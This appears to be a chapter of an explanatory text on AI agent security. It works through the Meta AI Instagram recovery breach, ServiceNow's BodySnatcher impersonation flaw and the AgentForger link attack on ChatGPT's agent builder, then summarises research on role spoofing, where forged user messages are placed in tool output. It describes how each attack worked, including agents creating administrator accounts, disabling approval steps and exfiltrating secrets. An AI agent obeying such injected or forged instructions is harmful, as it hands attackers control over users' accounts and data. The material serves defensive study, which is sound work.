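Attackers had noticed the weakness by the end of March, when a Telegram channel posted about it, according to *Hackers Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to Instagram Accounts* (Koebler, 2026), a report by the technology site 404 Media. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) gives 17 April as the date of the breach. Both dates could be right, since people may have discussed the weakness before using it much, or 17 April may be the date of the earliest takeover Meta could trace.

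Much of the trade was in short usernames, which collectors buy. Koebler saw long lists on Telegram that paired each username with the city associated with the account. According to Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, the attackers claimed to have taken usernames worth more than half a million dollars in all.

The method spread widely on 31 May. That weekend, attackers posted pro-Iranian images on the dormant Obama White House account and the account of the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member. Meta says it discovered the flaw on 31 May, disabled the tool the same day and cancelled the reset links it had already sent. Koebler's report appeared on 1 June, and Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company had resolved the issue.

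Some people doubted this. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* and Whittaker's (2026) *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* both mention reports of attacks after the announcement. Whittaker adds that Instagram was sending password reset notices to affected users at about the same time. Some owners may have mistaken those notices for new attacks or discovered an older theft late, but the public evidence doesn't show whether this happened.

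### How many people lost accounts

Meta told Maine that the breach had affected 20,225 people, 30 of them in the state. That figure is probably a maximum, although Whittaker reports it as "at least 20,225". Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, gives 37 as an "upper bound" for that state. Meta had counted accounts without two-factor authentication that had a password reset through the tool and then a login that was probably the attacker's. Some of those logins may have been the real owners'. If Meta used the same method for the total, the true number of thefts is somewhat lower than 20,225, while the number of improper resets could be higher.

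ClaimDepot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) treats all 20,225 users as Americans. Maine's form records only the total number of people affected, and the state figures look low if everyone affected was American. Maine has about 0.4% of the US population and Nebraska about 0.6%, so an even spread would put roughly 80 victims in Maine and 120 in Nebraska. The total may therefore include people abroad, though attackers looking for short usernames had no reason to target states in proportion to their population.

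An attacker who got into an account could have read its private messages, contact details and date of birth. Meta told Nebraska that it did not know what information, if any, the attackers had accessed. According to IBTimes UK's *The Chatbot Asked No Questions* (2026), Stone called the claim that the breach had exposed world leaders' messages "totally false".

The letters to state attorneys general are breach notices, not penalties. ClaimDepot reports that Vermont also received one. Meta gave 19 June as the date for notifying users and did not offer them identity-theft protection. ClassActionU (2026), a claims site, advertised an investigation of the breach, which can precede a lawsuit.

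### A reset link sent to the wrong person

In an ordinary password reset, the service sends a link to the email address the owner registered earlier. Anyone can request the link, but only someone who can read the owner's email can use it.

Meta's tool, which its letter calls High Touch Support, let the person asking supply an address. The system should have rejected the request if this address didn't match the one on the account. According to Meta, a bug kept it from checking this properly, so it sent the link to the new address. Whoever had asked could then choose a new password.

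Press reports add an intermediate step. In a video described by Krebs on Security, the assistant sent a one-time code to the new address, and the attacker used it to reset the password. The code proves only that the requester can read mail at the address they just supplied, which a thief can do as easily as the owner. It looks like an identity check because people are used to receiving codes when they log in. Doug and Mira made a similar mistake when they asked a possibly stolen Discord account whether someone had stolen it.

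The tool was also a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. The attackers could not reset a stranger's password themselves, so they gave the username to the tool, which could reset it for them.

### Location and device as evidence

The attackers also used a VPN, a service that relays internet traffic through a server elsewhere, to appear to be in or near the owner's home area. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) infers that the assistant relied on location in deciding whom to help. Meta's letter doesn't confirm this, but the company had advertised location as a sign of identity in *Account recovery & support*, which describes familiar devices and locations as "making it easier to confirm your identity".

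A matching location is weak evidence that someone owns the account, because an attacker can choose it. A VPN replaces the attacker's location with the server's, and attackers could find out which city to pick from the lists on Telegram. Even without a VPN, everybody else in the owner's city would match. A mismatch is more informative, since a sudden login from another continent warrants a further check, but owners who are travelling also cause mismatches.

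In its March announcement, Meta described an AI system that had prevented a takeover by detecting the combination of a new location, a changed password and profile edits. The attackers' VPN would have hidden the new location.

A familiar device can be much better evidence, depending on how the service recognises it. An attacker can imitate the phone model and browser version that a device reports, but can't easily copy a secret key stored on the phone. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* from NIST, the US standards agency, let a service use location data and device identity to judge risk, but don't count either as an authentication factor. They do count a cryptographic key that the owner has registered. However, people often need account recovery because they have lost the phone that held the key.

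### Whether two-factor authentication helped

Two-factor authentication (2FA) requires a password and a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from the owner's phone. IBTimes UK reported on 2 June that researchers disagreed about whether 2FA had stopped the attacks. Some said attackers had still hit accounts with 2FA, while others thought any second factor would probably have blocked the attacks.

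Meta explained in its letter that an attacker who reset a password could log in only if the owner had not turned on 2FA, which resolves most of the confusion about accounts with 2FA. On 10 June, Engadget corrected its article to say that attackers had targeted these protected accounts with password resets but had not taken them over. The attackers had told Krebs on Security much the same. The researchers who saw attacks on protected accounts had probably seen the resets.

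The second factor helped because the tool replaced only the password. If a recovery tool can also turn off 2FA or register a different phone, anyone who deceives it can get past both factors. Meta's *Customer support* lists setting up 2FA among the assistant's functions. This is useful to someone who has already proved their identity, but a thief who had just taken over an unprotected account could use it to keep the owner out.

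### Was it the chatbot or the code?

Meta says the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blames "a bug in a separate code path". Outside experts put more of the blame on the chatbot. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as eager to help as human support staff and as open to persuasion. Experts quoted by Reuters in *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (Khaleej Times, 2026) classed the attack as prompt injection and said the attackers had persuaded the chatbot.

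Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about the security of language models, thought the attack hardly qualified as prompt injection. He blamed Meta for connecting a support bot to a process that could hand over an account in one step. Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift told Reuters that the model had "privileged actions without privileged access controls".

The public demonstrations mostly support Willison. The attackers made a short, polite request, with no hidden command or invented emergency. A post on one Telegram channel mentioned "convincing" the assistant, but the exchange Koebler describes contains hardly any argument. This also fits Meta's explanation, because if the system never compared the two addresses, attackers didn't need to persuade the assistant.

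Meta's defence still depends on defining "the tool" narrowly, as the part that talked to people and not the code that acted on their requests. Westnedge's criticism is compatible with the bug Meta describes, since the missing comparison was an access control. Meta's logs could show how much the chatbot itself contributed. If it refused some requests and then granted them after people reworded them, persuasion mattered. The language model was incidental to the flaw if an ordinary web form connected to the same code would also have sent the link, though the model may have made the flaw easier to find and use.

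The two explanations suggest different repairs. Meta has promised to fix the address check before it relaunches the tool and to review similar recovery processes across its services. If persuasion was the problem, the obvious response would be to train the model to resist it, but training would have to work extremely well. Suppose a model wrongly grants a fraction $p$ of fraudulent requests, and an attacker makes $n$ independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is

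$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If the model wrongly grants one request in a thousand, an attacker who makes a thousand attempts has about a 63% chance of taking over at least one account. Limits on repeated attempts would help, but attackers can spread their requests over many usernames.

Meta's proposed fix, a comparison in ordinary code, works under either explanation as long as the model can't override it. It would therefore work even if Meta's account of the cause is incomplete.

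### Recovering an account without the old email

The repaired check creates a problem for owners who have lost access to both their account and their registered email. If the service refuses every new address, these owners can't use it to recover their accounts, but if it makes an exception for anyone with a convincing story, the original flaw returns. Krebs on Security quotes a security blog's complaint that recovering an Instagram account could take weeks, and the blog presumes that Meta introduced the assistant to spare people the wait.

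NIST's guidelines give account owners several ways to regain access. An owner can present a recovery code saved earlier, receive one at a contact address the service has already validated, get help from people nominated in advance, or repeat the identity check from when the account was opened. All of these methods check the requester against something established before the request. The guidelines also require the service to notify the account holder of any recovery.

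Instagram can't use all of these methods for everyone, because many users never proved their identity when they joined. In 2025, Meta added an optional selfie video as a recovery method. That could help someone whose account contains pictures of them, but not a company such as Sephora, which has no face to compare with the video.

For the remaining cases, a service could warn every contact address on file and wait several days before changing anything, to give the owner time to object. The delay would annoy genuine owners. It would also do little to protect an account that nobody monitors, and the Obama White House account had not posted since 2017.

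### What the agent can safely do

A support agent can handle most of the conversation without deciding whether the requester owns the account. It can find out what has gone wrong, explain the options, take the username and start a reset, but it should have no control over where the reset link is sent.

Engineers can enforce this in the design of the reset function. If the function accepts a username and an email address, the model can pass along an attacker's address. If it accepts only a username, and the recovery service looks up the address itself, the model cannot send the link elsewhere. An attacker who persuades the model can then only trigger an unwanted email to the account's owner.

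Changing the registered address or removing a second factor needs a separate process. The agent can open the request and tell the person which proof to provide, but a recovery service outside the model should check the proof and make the change. If the automatic checks can't settle a case, such as a dispute over a company's account, the agent can collect the documents and pass them to a trained employee. That employee also needs firm rules, since Goldin's comparison with human support staff implies that people can be tricked in the same way.

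The agent also shouldn't reveal the registered email address to someone who hasn't proved they own the account, or accept a correct guess at the address as proof. Many people may know an owner's email address without being able to read the mail sent there. This difference also matters for the flaw in ServiceNow's AI agents.

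## ServiceNow's AI agents and the shared secret

Many large organisations use ServiceNow's platform to run their help desks. Because of a flaw in ServiceNow's software, an attacker only had to state an administrator's email address for the software to treat his messages as the administrator's. Taking over an Instagram account required more, since the attacker had to supply an email address whose mail he could read.

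Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found the flaw and named it BodySnatcher. He reported it on 23 October 2025. ServiceNow fixed it a week later and made it public on 12 January 2026 as CVE-2025-12420. NVD's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail* lists ServiceNow's own severity score of 9.3 out of 10. AppOmni calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability yet found, but the company sells a product that protects ServiceNow's agents.

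### How a chat message reaches ServiceNow

ServiceNow has long offered a chatbot called Virtual Agent, which employees can use from other services. For example, an employee might order a laptop by typing a request in Slack, a workplace chat service. A program called an integration passes the message to ServiceNow, which has to verify that it came from the company's Slack integration and identify the employee who wrote it.

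The integration can prove its identity with a fixed secret, which works like a password for a program. ServiceNow can identify the employee through "auto-linking", which matches a person on the outside service to a ServiceNow account. It then treats the conversation as coming from that user and applies their permissions.

This arrangement can be reasonable. Slack has already logged the employee in, so ServiceNow can rely on Slack's check, and the secret shows that the information came through the right integration. But anyone who holds the secret can claim to be any employee.

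### One secret for every customer

When ServiceNow added AI agents, it also added new connections through which outside programs could reach them. Costello found two faults in these connections.

Every customer's installation came with the same secret, which never changed. Anyone who learned it could present it to any other customer that had the connections switched on. Auto-linking required only an email address. If the address belonged to a ServiceNow user, the software linked the caller to that user's account.

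Each fault would have done less harm without the other. According to Costello, the secret alone gave a caller no special privileges, because ServiceNow still treated him as an unidentified outsider. If each customer had had its own well-kept secret, an attacker would have had to steal one before exploiting the weak linking, and the theft would have exposed only that customer. Together, the faults let a stranger impersonate any user whose email address he knew. Work addresses are usually easy to find, and many companies build them from employees' names.

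### Why the login checks never ran

Many of ServiceNow's customers use single sign-on, in which employees log in to a central identity service that then confirms their identity to other software. Customers may also require multi-factor authentication (MFA); Instagram's 2FA is one form of it. Both checks happen when somebody logs in.

Costello sent his request to the interface for integrations, where the software checked the secret, looked up the email address and attached the administrator's account to the conversation. He didn't log in as the administrator, and nothing on that route contacted the identity service or required a code. A company could have been exposed even if it had given every employee a hardware security key.

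Costello's demonstration ended with a login to a new account. He argues that single sign-on would have been only a small obstacle at that stage. The attacker already controlled an agent with an administrator's permissions and could have had it allow direct logins, or could have taken data without logging in at all.

### From a chatbot to an administrator's account

Virtual Agent follows fixed conversations, which ServiceNow calls topics. A developer writes each topic for a particular job, such as resetting a password or filing a support ticket, and the chatbot can do only what the developer has provided for. Costello judged that the two faults posed a fairly small risk when attackers could reach only this chatbot. An attacker could write to a human help-desk worker in an administrator's name, but the replies would go to a preset address where the attacker couldn't read them.

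The AI agents made the false identity far more useful to an attacker. ServiceNow required a ServiceNow account to use its separate entry point for outside agents, but that entry point worked by repackaging each request and putting it in the chatbot's queue. Costello found that a caller without an account could start an agent by sending an equivalent request through the chatbot's interface. The agent only had to be active, and the calling user had to have the necessary permissions, although customers had generally believed that an agent could be reached only if someone had deployed it to a chat channel.

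One sample agent that ServiceNow shipped to customers could create records in any database table. ServiceNow stores user accounts and administrator roles as records, so the agent could create administrators. In his test, Costello had the agent create an account and give it the administrator role. He then set a password through the ordinary "forgot password" page and logged in with full access.

An impostor using the old chatbot was limited to its prewritten topics, none of which created administrators. A general-purpose agent accepts any goal that its tools can carry out, so its permissions have to set the limit. ServiceNow classified the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", which fits the sample agent well. It fits the identity faults less well, since reducing the agent's privileges would not have stopped an attacker from impersonating a user.

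### Why a more careful agent would not have helped

Ash and Pinchy, the agents in the earlier cases, each had a clue that someone was deceiving them. Ash noticed that two names shared one user ID, and the person impersonating Dan wrote to Pinchy from an outside address. ServiceNow's agent had no such clue. When it started, the platform loaded the calling user's name and other details into its short-term memory, and those details were the real administrator's. The remedy proposed for Ash, comparing the account ID with a stored one, would not have exposed the attacker because the IDs would have matched.

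The permission checks also worked. Hardy's colleagues had tried to fix the confused deputy problem by letting a program act with its user's authority, and ServiceNow checked the user's permissions before it ran an agent. But authentication had failed, so ServiceNow checked the administrator's permissions instead of the attacker's. In its advisory, which The Hacker News (2026) quotes, ServiceNow says that an attacker could "perform the operations that the impersonated user is entitled to perform".

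ServiceNow had set its record-creating tool to a supervised mode, so the agent paused for confirmation before creating the account and again before granting the role. Its questions went to the preset address, where Costello couldn't see them. But he knew they were coming and sent his approval anyway, and the platform accepted it as the administrator's.

This confirmation gave little protection because the same unverified caller could both make the request and approve it. Requiring the approval to include a random code from the question would have stopped an attacker who couldn't read the question. A prompt on a phone the administrator had already registered would have been better still, since it would also have alerted the administrator.

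The agent could have stopped this attack by refusing to create administrators for anyone. But real administrators create other administrators, and nothing the agent received distinguished Costello from a real one. The people who configure the agent should decide whether it can create administrators at all.

### What ServiceNow changed

ServiceNow replaced the secret and removed the sample agent. It updated most of the installations it hosts on 30 October 2025 and gave patches to customers who run the software themselves. AppOmni says hosted customers don't need to do anything. But ServiceNow's description in MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the flaw's entry in the public catalogue, mentions updates provided to "hosted customers with unique configurations", some of whom may have had to install the updates themselves.

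ServiceNow said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before the October patch, according to CyberScoop. The catalogue entry includes an assessment from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, dated 14 January 2026. CISA recorded no exploitation but judged that attackers could automate the attack and would gain total control if it succeeded.

The lack of evidence is somewhat reassuring, but such an attack could be hard to spot. The platform would have attributed the impostor's actions to a real user, and because all customers shared the same secret, it couldn't be used to identify who had presented it. An unexplained new administrator would be a better sign of an attack, though an attacker who only wanted to read data wouldn't need to create one.

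Costello calls the repairs "point-in-time fixes". The new secret could leak too, and customers can build agents as powerful as the one ServiceNow removed. His list of ServiceNow's immediate repairs doesn't include a change to the email-only linking. He mainly recommends requiring MFA whenever the software links an outside identity to an account, which would have stopped the impersonation even with the secret exposed. Customers can't do this just by changing a setting, because the script that links the accounts also has to carry out the MFA check.

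He also recommends reviewing agents before they go into use and switching off those nobody needs. ServiceNow flags agents as dormant after 90 days without use, but they can still run until someone deactivates them. Short-lived signed credentials would address a different part of the problem, since a stolen one would soon expire.

### A link that submitted its own instructions

MFA at the linking stage would confirm that the administrator had approved the connection, but not who wrote the later messages. In 2026, researchers found a flaw in ChatGPT that let an attacker insert their own text into a properly logged-in employee's session.

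The flaw was in OpenAI's workspace agents, which businesses use to automate office tasks. An employee describes the agent they want to a chat-based builder, connects the agent to services such as Outlook or Slack, and can schedule it to run unattended. ITPro's *Four things you need to know about OpenAI’s new workspace agents* quotes OpenAI as saying that customers can make an agent ask permission before sensitive steps, such as sending an email.

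Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security for AI agents, found that a link to the builder could contain a message. When a logged-in employee opened the link, the page put the message in the text box and submitted it. The researchers called the attack AgentForger. It worked only if the employee had access to workspace agents and had already connected at least one outside service. Because of that connection, ChatGPT didn't show a new consent screen.

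In the demonstration, the message told the builder to create an agent, connect it to the employee's services, turn off its approval step and run it every five minutes. The builder did this after one click. On each run, the new agent looked for emails from the attacker, followed their instructions and emailed back the results. In further tests, Zenity Labs had it map an organisation's staff and projects, find a password in Slack, and send colleagues a link to a fake login page from the employee's own Teams account.

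The attacker's emails didn't have to imitate anyone, because the forged agent's instructions told it to obey emails from the attacker's address. OpenAI's rules let a higher-ranked message delegate authority to an email in this way, so a model that followed the instruction hierarchy perfectly would have obeyed the attacker's emails.

### Who was logged in and who wrote the message

AgentForger is a new version of cross-site request forgery, an old web attack. After a person logs in to a website, the browser stores a piece of data that identifies the session and sends it automatically with later requests. A malicious link can therefore trigger a request the person never intended, and the website receives it with a valid session attached. The traditional attack causes one unwanted action, such as a changed setting, but AgentForger produced an agent that kept accepting commands after the employee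 had closed the page.

Websites often defend against such forgeries by placing a random value in their own pages and rejecting requests that lack it, since an outside site can't read the value. That defence would probably not have stopped AgentForger, because ChatGPT's own page submitted the attacker's message and could have included the right value.

In this case, the session was good evidence that the employee herself was logged in and had clicked the link, but not that she had written the message or even read it. The page took the text from the link, so the software could have recorded where it came from, but the builder acted on it as if she had typed it. Zenity Labs calls this an "agent trust failure", in which the platform assumes that the user meant to create, approve and schedule the agent.

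A more suspicious model might have helped here, unlike in the ServiceNow case. The builder received a request to disable approvals and take orders from an email address, which is odd coming from any employee. But an attacker could have made the request sound more ordinary, and some employees do want agents that act on emails without asking.

Zenity Labs reported the flaw on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June. According to Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026), OpenAI removed the part of the link that could contain a message. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* reports no evidence that attackers had used the flaw.

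That repair closed the route from the link to the builder. Zenity Labs also identified a second cause: the message creating an agent could turn off the agent's approval step. Zenity Labs doesn't say whether OpenAI changed this. If the builder still allows it, an attacker who finds another way to get text submitted could repeat the attack.

OpenAI could have left the message in the text box until the employee pressed send. This would have been safer than submitting it automatically, but people often send text they haven't read closely. The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* shows that the phishing email in the demonstration advertised a time-saving agent template, so an employee who wanted the template might well have pressed send.

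A separate approval screen would be harder to bypass. Before an agent went live, ordinary code could list the services the agent would reach, how often it would run and which actions it could take without asking. The employee would have to approve that list with a click that neither the link nor the builder could make for her. She might still approve it carelessly, but the screen would at least have shown her what the agent could do.

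## Web pages and emails that pass for the user

In the AgentForger attack, ChatGPT's own page submitted the attacker's text as if the employee had typed it. An attacker can sometimes get the same result by writing a web page or an email that reads like a message from the user. When the agent opens it with a tool, the software correctly labels the text as tool output, but the model follows part of it as if the user had asked.

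Ye and colleagues call the model's mistake role confusion, in which the model internally attributes text to a role other than its labelled one. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) uses the term role spoofing for an attack that exploits this mistake to pose as the user. The mistake is odd because the model receives all the information it needs to avoid it.

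### Chat templates and special tokens

A chat template is a set of formatting rules for turning a conversation into one sequence of tokens. It marks where each message starts and ends and which role it has. Marking a new message with ordinary text, such as "User:", would create the same weakness that SQL injection exploits, because anyone who could get text into the conversation could type the same characters and start a fake message.

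Modern templates prevent this with special tokens. A program called a tokenizer converts text into tokens, each with a number from a fixed list. Only the template can put a special token's number into the sequence. If someone types the characters of a special token into an email, the tokenizer splits them into several ordinary tokens, so the model receives different numbers even though the text looks identical on a screen.

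A role name, an ordinary word such as "user" or "tool", follows the marker that starts a message. An email can contain the same word, so the word alone doesn't establish the role of the text around it. But the model could always find the true role by reading the word after the most recent real start marker. If a web page contains a fake user message, the most recent real marker is still the one that opened the tool output, and the word after it is "tool".

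### Why a model may never learn the rule

Edelman and colleagues prove that a tiny transformer, the kind of neural network behind these models, could follow this rule with only two layers. In the first layer, each token collects information from the token before it. A role word thereby acquires a record of whether it follows a real start marker, an imitation or neither. The second layer scores every position so far and reads the role from the position with the highest score. Leaving out a term that they need only for a different rule, the score of position $j$ is

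$$S_j = \kappa j + \beta\left(n_j + s_j^{\text{real}} + \eta\, s_j^{\text{fake}}\right).$$

Here $n_j$ is 1 if the token is the word "user" or "tool", and 0 otherwise. The next two terms are close to 1 if a real marker or an imitation comes just before the token. Because $\beta$ is large, a role word that follows a marker outscores everything else, and the small bonus $\kappa j$ selects the latest such word. The number $\eta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much an imitation marker counts.

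With $\eta = 0$, the network always identifies the true role. With $\eta = 1$, it uses the latest role word after any marker, real or imitation. In a conversation without imitation markers, $s_j^{\text{fake}}$ is zero everywhere and the two settings produce the same calculations, so training on such conversations does not favor the safe setting, $\eta = 0$.

A model could also ignore the markers and guess from the wording, since short requests usually come from users and blocks of structured data usually come from tools. Edelman and colleagues worked out how each rule would perform against different forgeries. Their results always hold, except those for guessing from the wording, which hold with high probability.

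| Rule for finding the role | Ordinary conversation | Imitated wording | Imitated markers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess from the wording | Correct | Fooled | Correct | Fooled |
| Trust any marker, real or imitation | Correct | Correct | Fooled | Fooled |
| Trust real markers only | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |

All three rules work on ordinary conversations, so a model can do very well in training while relying on either of the unsafe ones.

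### Measuring role confusion

Ye and colleagues wanted to know how much the labels affect a model's internal representation of text. They built role probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's activations (the numbers it computes for each token) to estimate which role the model has assigned to the text.

Ordinary conversations would have made poor training data for the probes. User messages carry the user label and also sound like users, so a probe could have learned to recognise either. Ye and colleagues instead took passages of web text that contained no instructions and put each identical passage under five labels: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Since only the label varied, the probes had to learn its effect on the activations. For a token $t$ with activations $h_t$, they define

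$$\text{Userness}(t) = P(\text{user} \mid h_t),$$

and they define a similar score for each of the other roles.

They then tried the probes on text whose label and style disagreed, and the wrong label made almost no difference. In a short conversation about gardening, the model's own reasoning scored 85% on average for the reasoning role with the original labels, 83% with every label removed, and 85% with the entire conversation labelled as the user's.

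To simulate an agent reading a web page, researchers took 200 real conversations and put the users' words under the tool label. If the label had determined which role the models perceived, Userness, the score for the user role, would have fallen to about zero. It stayed between 78.7% and 87.6% in three of the four models tested, and the reported range for all four was 76% to 88%. The score for the tool role never rose above 20%.

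Part of this may come from the probes, which Ye and colleagues trained on single messages. Edelman and colleagues found that probes trained on whole conversations detected forgeries more reliably. A second experiment is more convincing because it compared the probes' readings with what an agent did.

In this experiment, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained a command to send a file of secrets to an outside server. The researchers kept the command the same and surrounded it with one of 212 templates, some of which explicitly attributed it to the user. These made up only 24% of the templates but all of the top 5% by Userness. The model's activations had shifted towards "user" because the text on the page attributed the command to a user.

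Across 1,000 attempts, the agent sent the file 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. The command was the same in every attempt, so its content can't explain the difference. Userness also predicted success among the templates that named the user, which makes it less likely that the templates made the agent more obedient in some way unrelated to roles. In a separate test, Ye and colleagues found that text imitating a model's private reasoning could also lead models to do things they normally refused.

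### Recognising the attack or recognising the source

Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a model might resist a command hidden in a web page. It might identify the text as tool output and ignore any commands in it, however they are worded. Or it might recognise a request to upload secrets as a common attack it saw in training. Both would score equally well on a test of familiar attacks, but only the first should protect against a new kind.

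They conclude that current models rely on the second. Schneier (2026), in *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*, quotes their prediction that defence will remain "a perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models learn to perceive roles properly.

Relying on recognizing familiar attack patterns also makes an agent less useful. If the agent can't tell the owner from a web page, it has to treat every request to upload a file as suspicious, including the owner's. Ye and colleagues point out that control then shifts from the owner to the model, which decides which requests look acceptable.

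The paper's claim is broader than its evidence, which comes from probing four openly available models with between 20 and 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Larger commercial models may behave differently. The probes also can't be used to measure how much each cue matters to a model whose activations only its developer can read.

### Wording against markers

Edelman and colleagues took a more direct approach that also works on closed models. They gave a model a conversation, quoted a few words from it and asked whether those words came from a tool. In one version, they combined several genuine messages into one, so the wording suggested one sender and the real markers showed another. In the other, they filled every message with random internet text, so the wording gave no clue about the sender, and added imitation markers.

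Wording hardly ever misled Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, but the model failed on imitation markers. Wording misled GPT-5.4 more often. Style therefore doesn't dominate in every model, although Ye and colleagues' results might suggest that it does. Edelman and colleagues warn that their results depend on how they phrased the question and that a model may use different cues in different situations.

A forgery that imitates both the wording and the markers doesn't need to be tailored to a particular model's weakness. Researchers tested this combination on agents that had real tasks to do.

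### How often agents obeyed a forged user

The study began with AgentDojo, a 2024 test environment in which an agent uses tools to carry out a user's task while an attacker tries to divert it to a different task. For each model, the study used more than a hundred random pairs of user and attacker tasks from AgentDojo's workspace tasks.

In the control, a real user asked for the first task and then for the attacker's task. In the attack, the user asked only for the first task, and the tool output contained a forged continuation of the conversation in which the agent had finished that task and the user had then asked for the attacker's. The control matters because models refuse some of AgentDojo's attacker tasks even when the user requests them, and those refusals can't be used to judge whether the forgery worked.

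| Model | Did the task for the forged user | Did the task for the real user | Forged as a share of real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.7% | 28.6% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.2% | 46.9% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.8% | 49.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.7% | 66.6% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.2% | 65.5% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.0% | 34.8% | 63.1% |

Gemini 3 Pro, for example, did the attacker's task in 66.6% of cases when the real user asked and in 61.7% when the forged user asked. The ratio is

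$$\frac{61.7}{66.6} \approx 0.926,$$

so the forged user got 92.6% as much obedience as the real one.

The ratio measures how well the forgery worked, not how much damage an attacker could do. Opus 5 has the highest ratio, but it did fewer than a third of the attacker's tasks no matter who appeared to ask, while Gemini 3 Pro did nearly two-thirds of them for the forged user. Opus 5's ratio exceeds 100% by less than the margin of error, and Edelman and colleagues doubt that the model is more likely to obey forged users than real ones. It did no better than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, at telling the two apart.

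They also built a simpler test in which refusals would matter less. It has 24 tasks involving bank accounts, documents, calendars, email and heating controls, and any of them can serve as the user's task or the attacker's. In each, the agent has to look something up with one tool and then act on it with another. Some tasks are harmless when a user requests them but serious when an attacker does, such as sending the total on an invoice to an outside account.

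The attack succeeded in every case against GPT-5.4, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. It succeeded in 98.8% of cases against Sonnet 5, 98.5% against Gemini 3.5 Flash and 72.5% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only model to show much resistance here, yet on AgentDojo it obeyed the forged user almost as often as the real one. Opus 4.8 showed no resistance here but did resist on AgentDojo, so neither test gives a dependable ranking of the models.

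An attacker could use role spoofing against the payment agent in the invoice example without renaming an account or getting into the chat channel. The attacker would put the forged request inside the invoice, and the software would still correctly record that the invoice came from a tool.

### What the attacker was allowed to type

Edelman and colleagues assumed a permissive setting in which an attacker could insert any text, except real special tokens, into a tool's output unaltered. Real tools often escape such text, which means they alter quotation marks, line breaks and other characters that could interfere with their formatting.

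AgentDojo normally provides this protection by writing tool output in YAML format. The attack then failed against Opus 5, but GPT-5.4 still did the attacker's tasks 86.6% as often as it did them for a real user. The researchers also tried JSON, another common format, and escaped the quotation marks and line breaks in the attack. With JSON, the ratios were 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Opus 5.

The main results somewhat overstate what an attacker could do against tools that escape their output, but escaping doesn't solve the problem. Opus 5's resistance with YAML disappeared when the format changed, which suggests that developers shouldn't rely on a format just because it worked once.

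Researchers disagree somewhat about how well imitation markers work. Zhan and colleagues (2026) studied four families of open models and found the attack less effective without real special tokens. Edelman and colleagues cite this study but argue that properly constructed imitations still work, even on the newest closed models.

### Training against one forgery at a time

Developers can use adversarial training, which shows a model forged messages and teaches it to ignore them. The instruction-hierarchy training by Guo and colleagues is a broad version of this. Edelman and colleagues tested whether learning to resist one kind of forgery helps a model resist another.

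The researchers asked Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, who had sent various passages. It answered every question wrongly when misled by either wording or imitation markers. They then trained two versions of the model, one on each kind of forgery.

The version trained on misleading wording got every new example of misleading wording right. It still got every answer wrong when the forgery imitated Qwen's own markers, and 36.2% right when it imitated other markers. The version trained on imitation markers got every example with new markers right, including Qwen's own, but every example of misleading wording wrong.

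The equation above helps explain the first result. A model that has relied on wording can correct its mistakes by paying more attention to markers. But if the training examples contain no imitation markers, $\eta$ still has no effect on its answers, and the model never has to learn which markers are real. It moves from the first row of the table of rules to the second.

Edelman and colleagues saw this happen in tiny networks they trained from scratch. Early in training, some conversations had markers made of ordinary tokens, much like the web pages and scripts that real models learn from, which label speakers in plain text. The networks then learned to hold conversations marked with special tokens, and at that stage they relied on wording. After training against misleading wording, they relied on markers but treated those made of ordinary tokens as real.

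The failure in the other direction is harder to explain, because a model that trusted only real markers should also have resisted misleading wording. The version trained on imitation markers may have learned to distrust passages that contain them, which would be another case of recognising the attack instead of where the text came from.

Developers could train a model on both kinds of forgery, and Edelman and colleagues accept that future models may entirely resist the attacks they describe. But they argue that more examples don't guarantee that the model will learn the reliable rule. It may learn another shortcut that fails on a forgery nobody has thought of yet.

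### A role signal on every token

A template marks the role once, at the start of a message that may be thousands of tokens long. Some researchers have proposed adding a role embedding, a set of numbers that represents the role, to every token in the message. The software adds these numbers, so every token in a web page would be marked as "tool" no matter what an attacker wrote there. Related proposals leave gaps in the position numbering between messages or give each role a separate stream of tokens.

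Edelman and colleagues write that these designs made models more resistant to prompt injection in their inventors' tests, but that the tests didn't include forged special tokens. A permanent signal would make the true role easier to find, but the model would still have to learn to use it when the wording suggested a different role, and training on ordinary conversations might again fail to teach it this. Developers also have to build these changes into a model and train it to use them, so a company that rents access to someone else's model can't add them.

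### Comparing the model's reading with the true role

The software that assembles the conversation has access to the true role of every message. If it could also detect which role the model had assigned, it could raise an alarm when the two differed.

Edelman and colleagues first tried quoting part of an earlier message and asking the model whether the user had sent it. In 1,000 attacked conversations, Qwen3.5-27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B revealed the mistake every time, and neither raised a false alarm in 1,000 clean ones. But an attacker can also write text to evade this check. When the researchers added an instruction to attribute everything to a tool, the check detected none of the forgeries with Gemma and a quarter of them with Qwen. The check also takes extra computing time.

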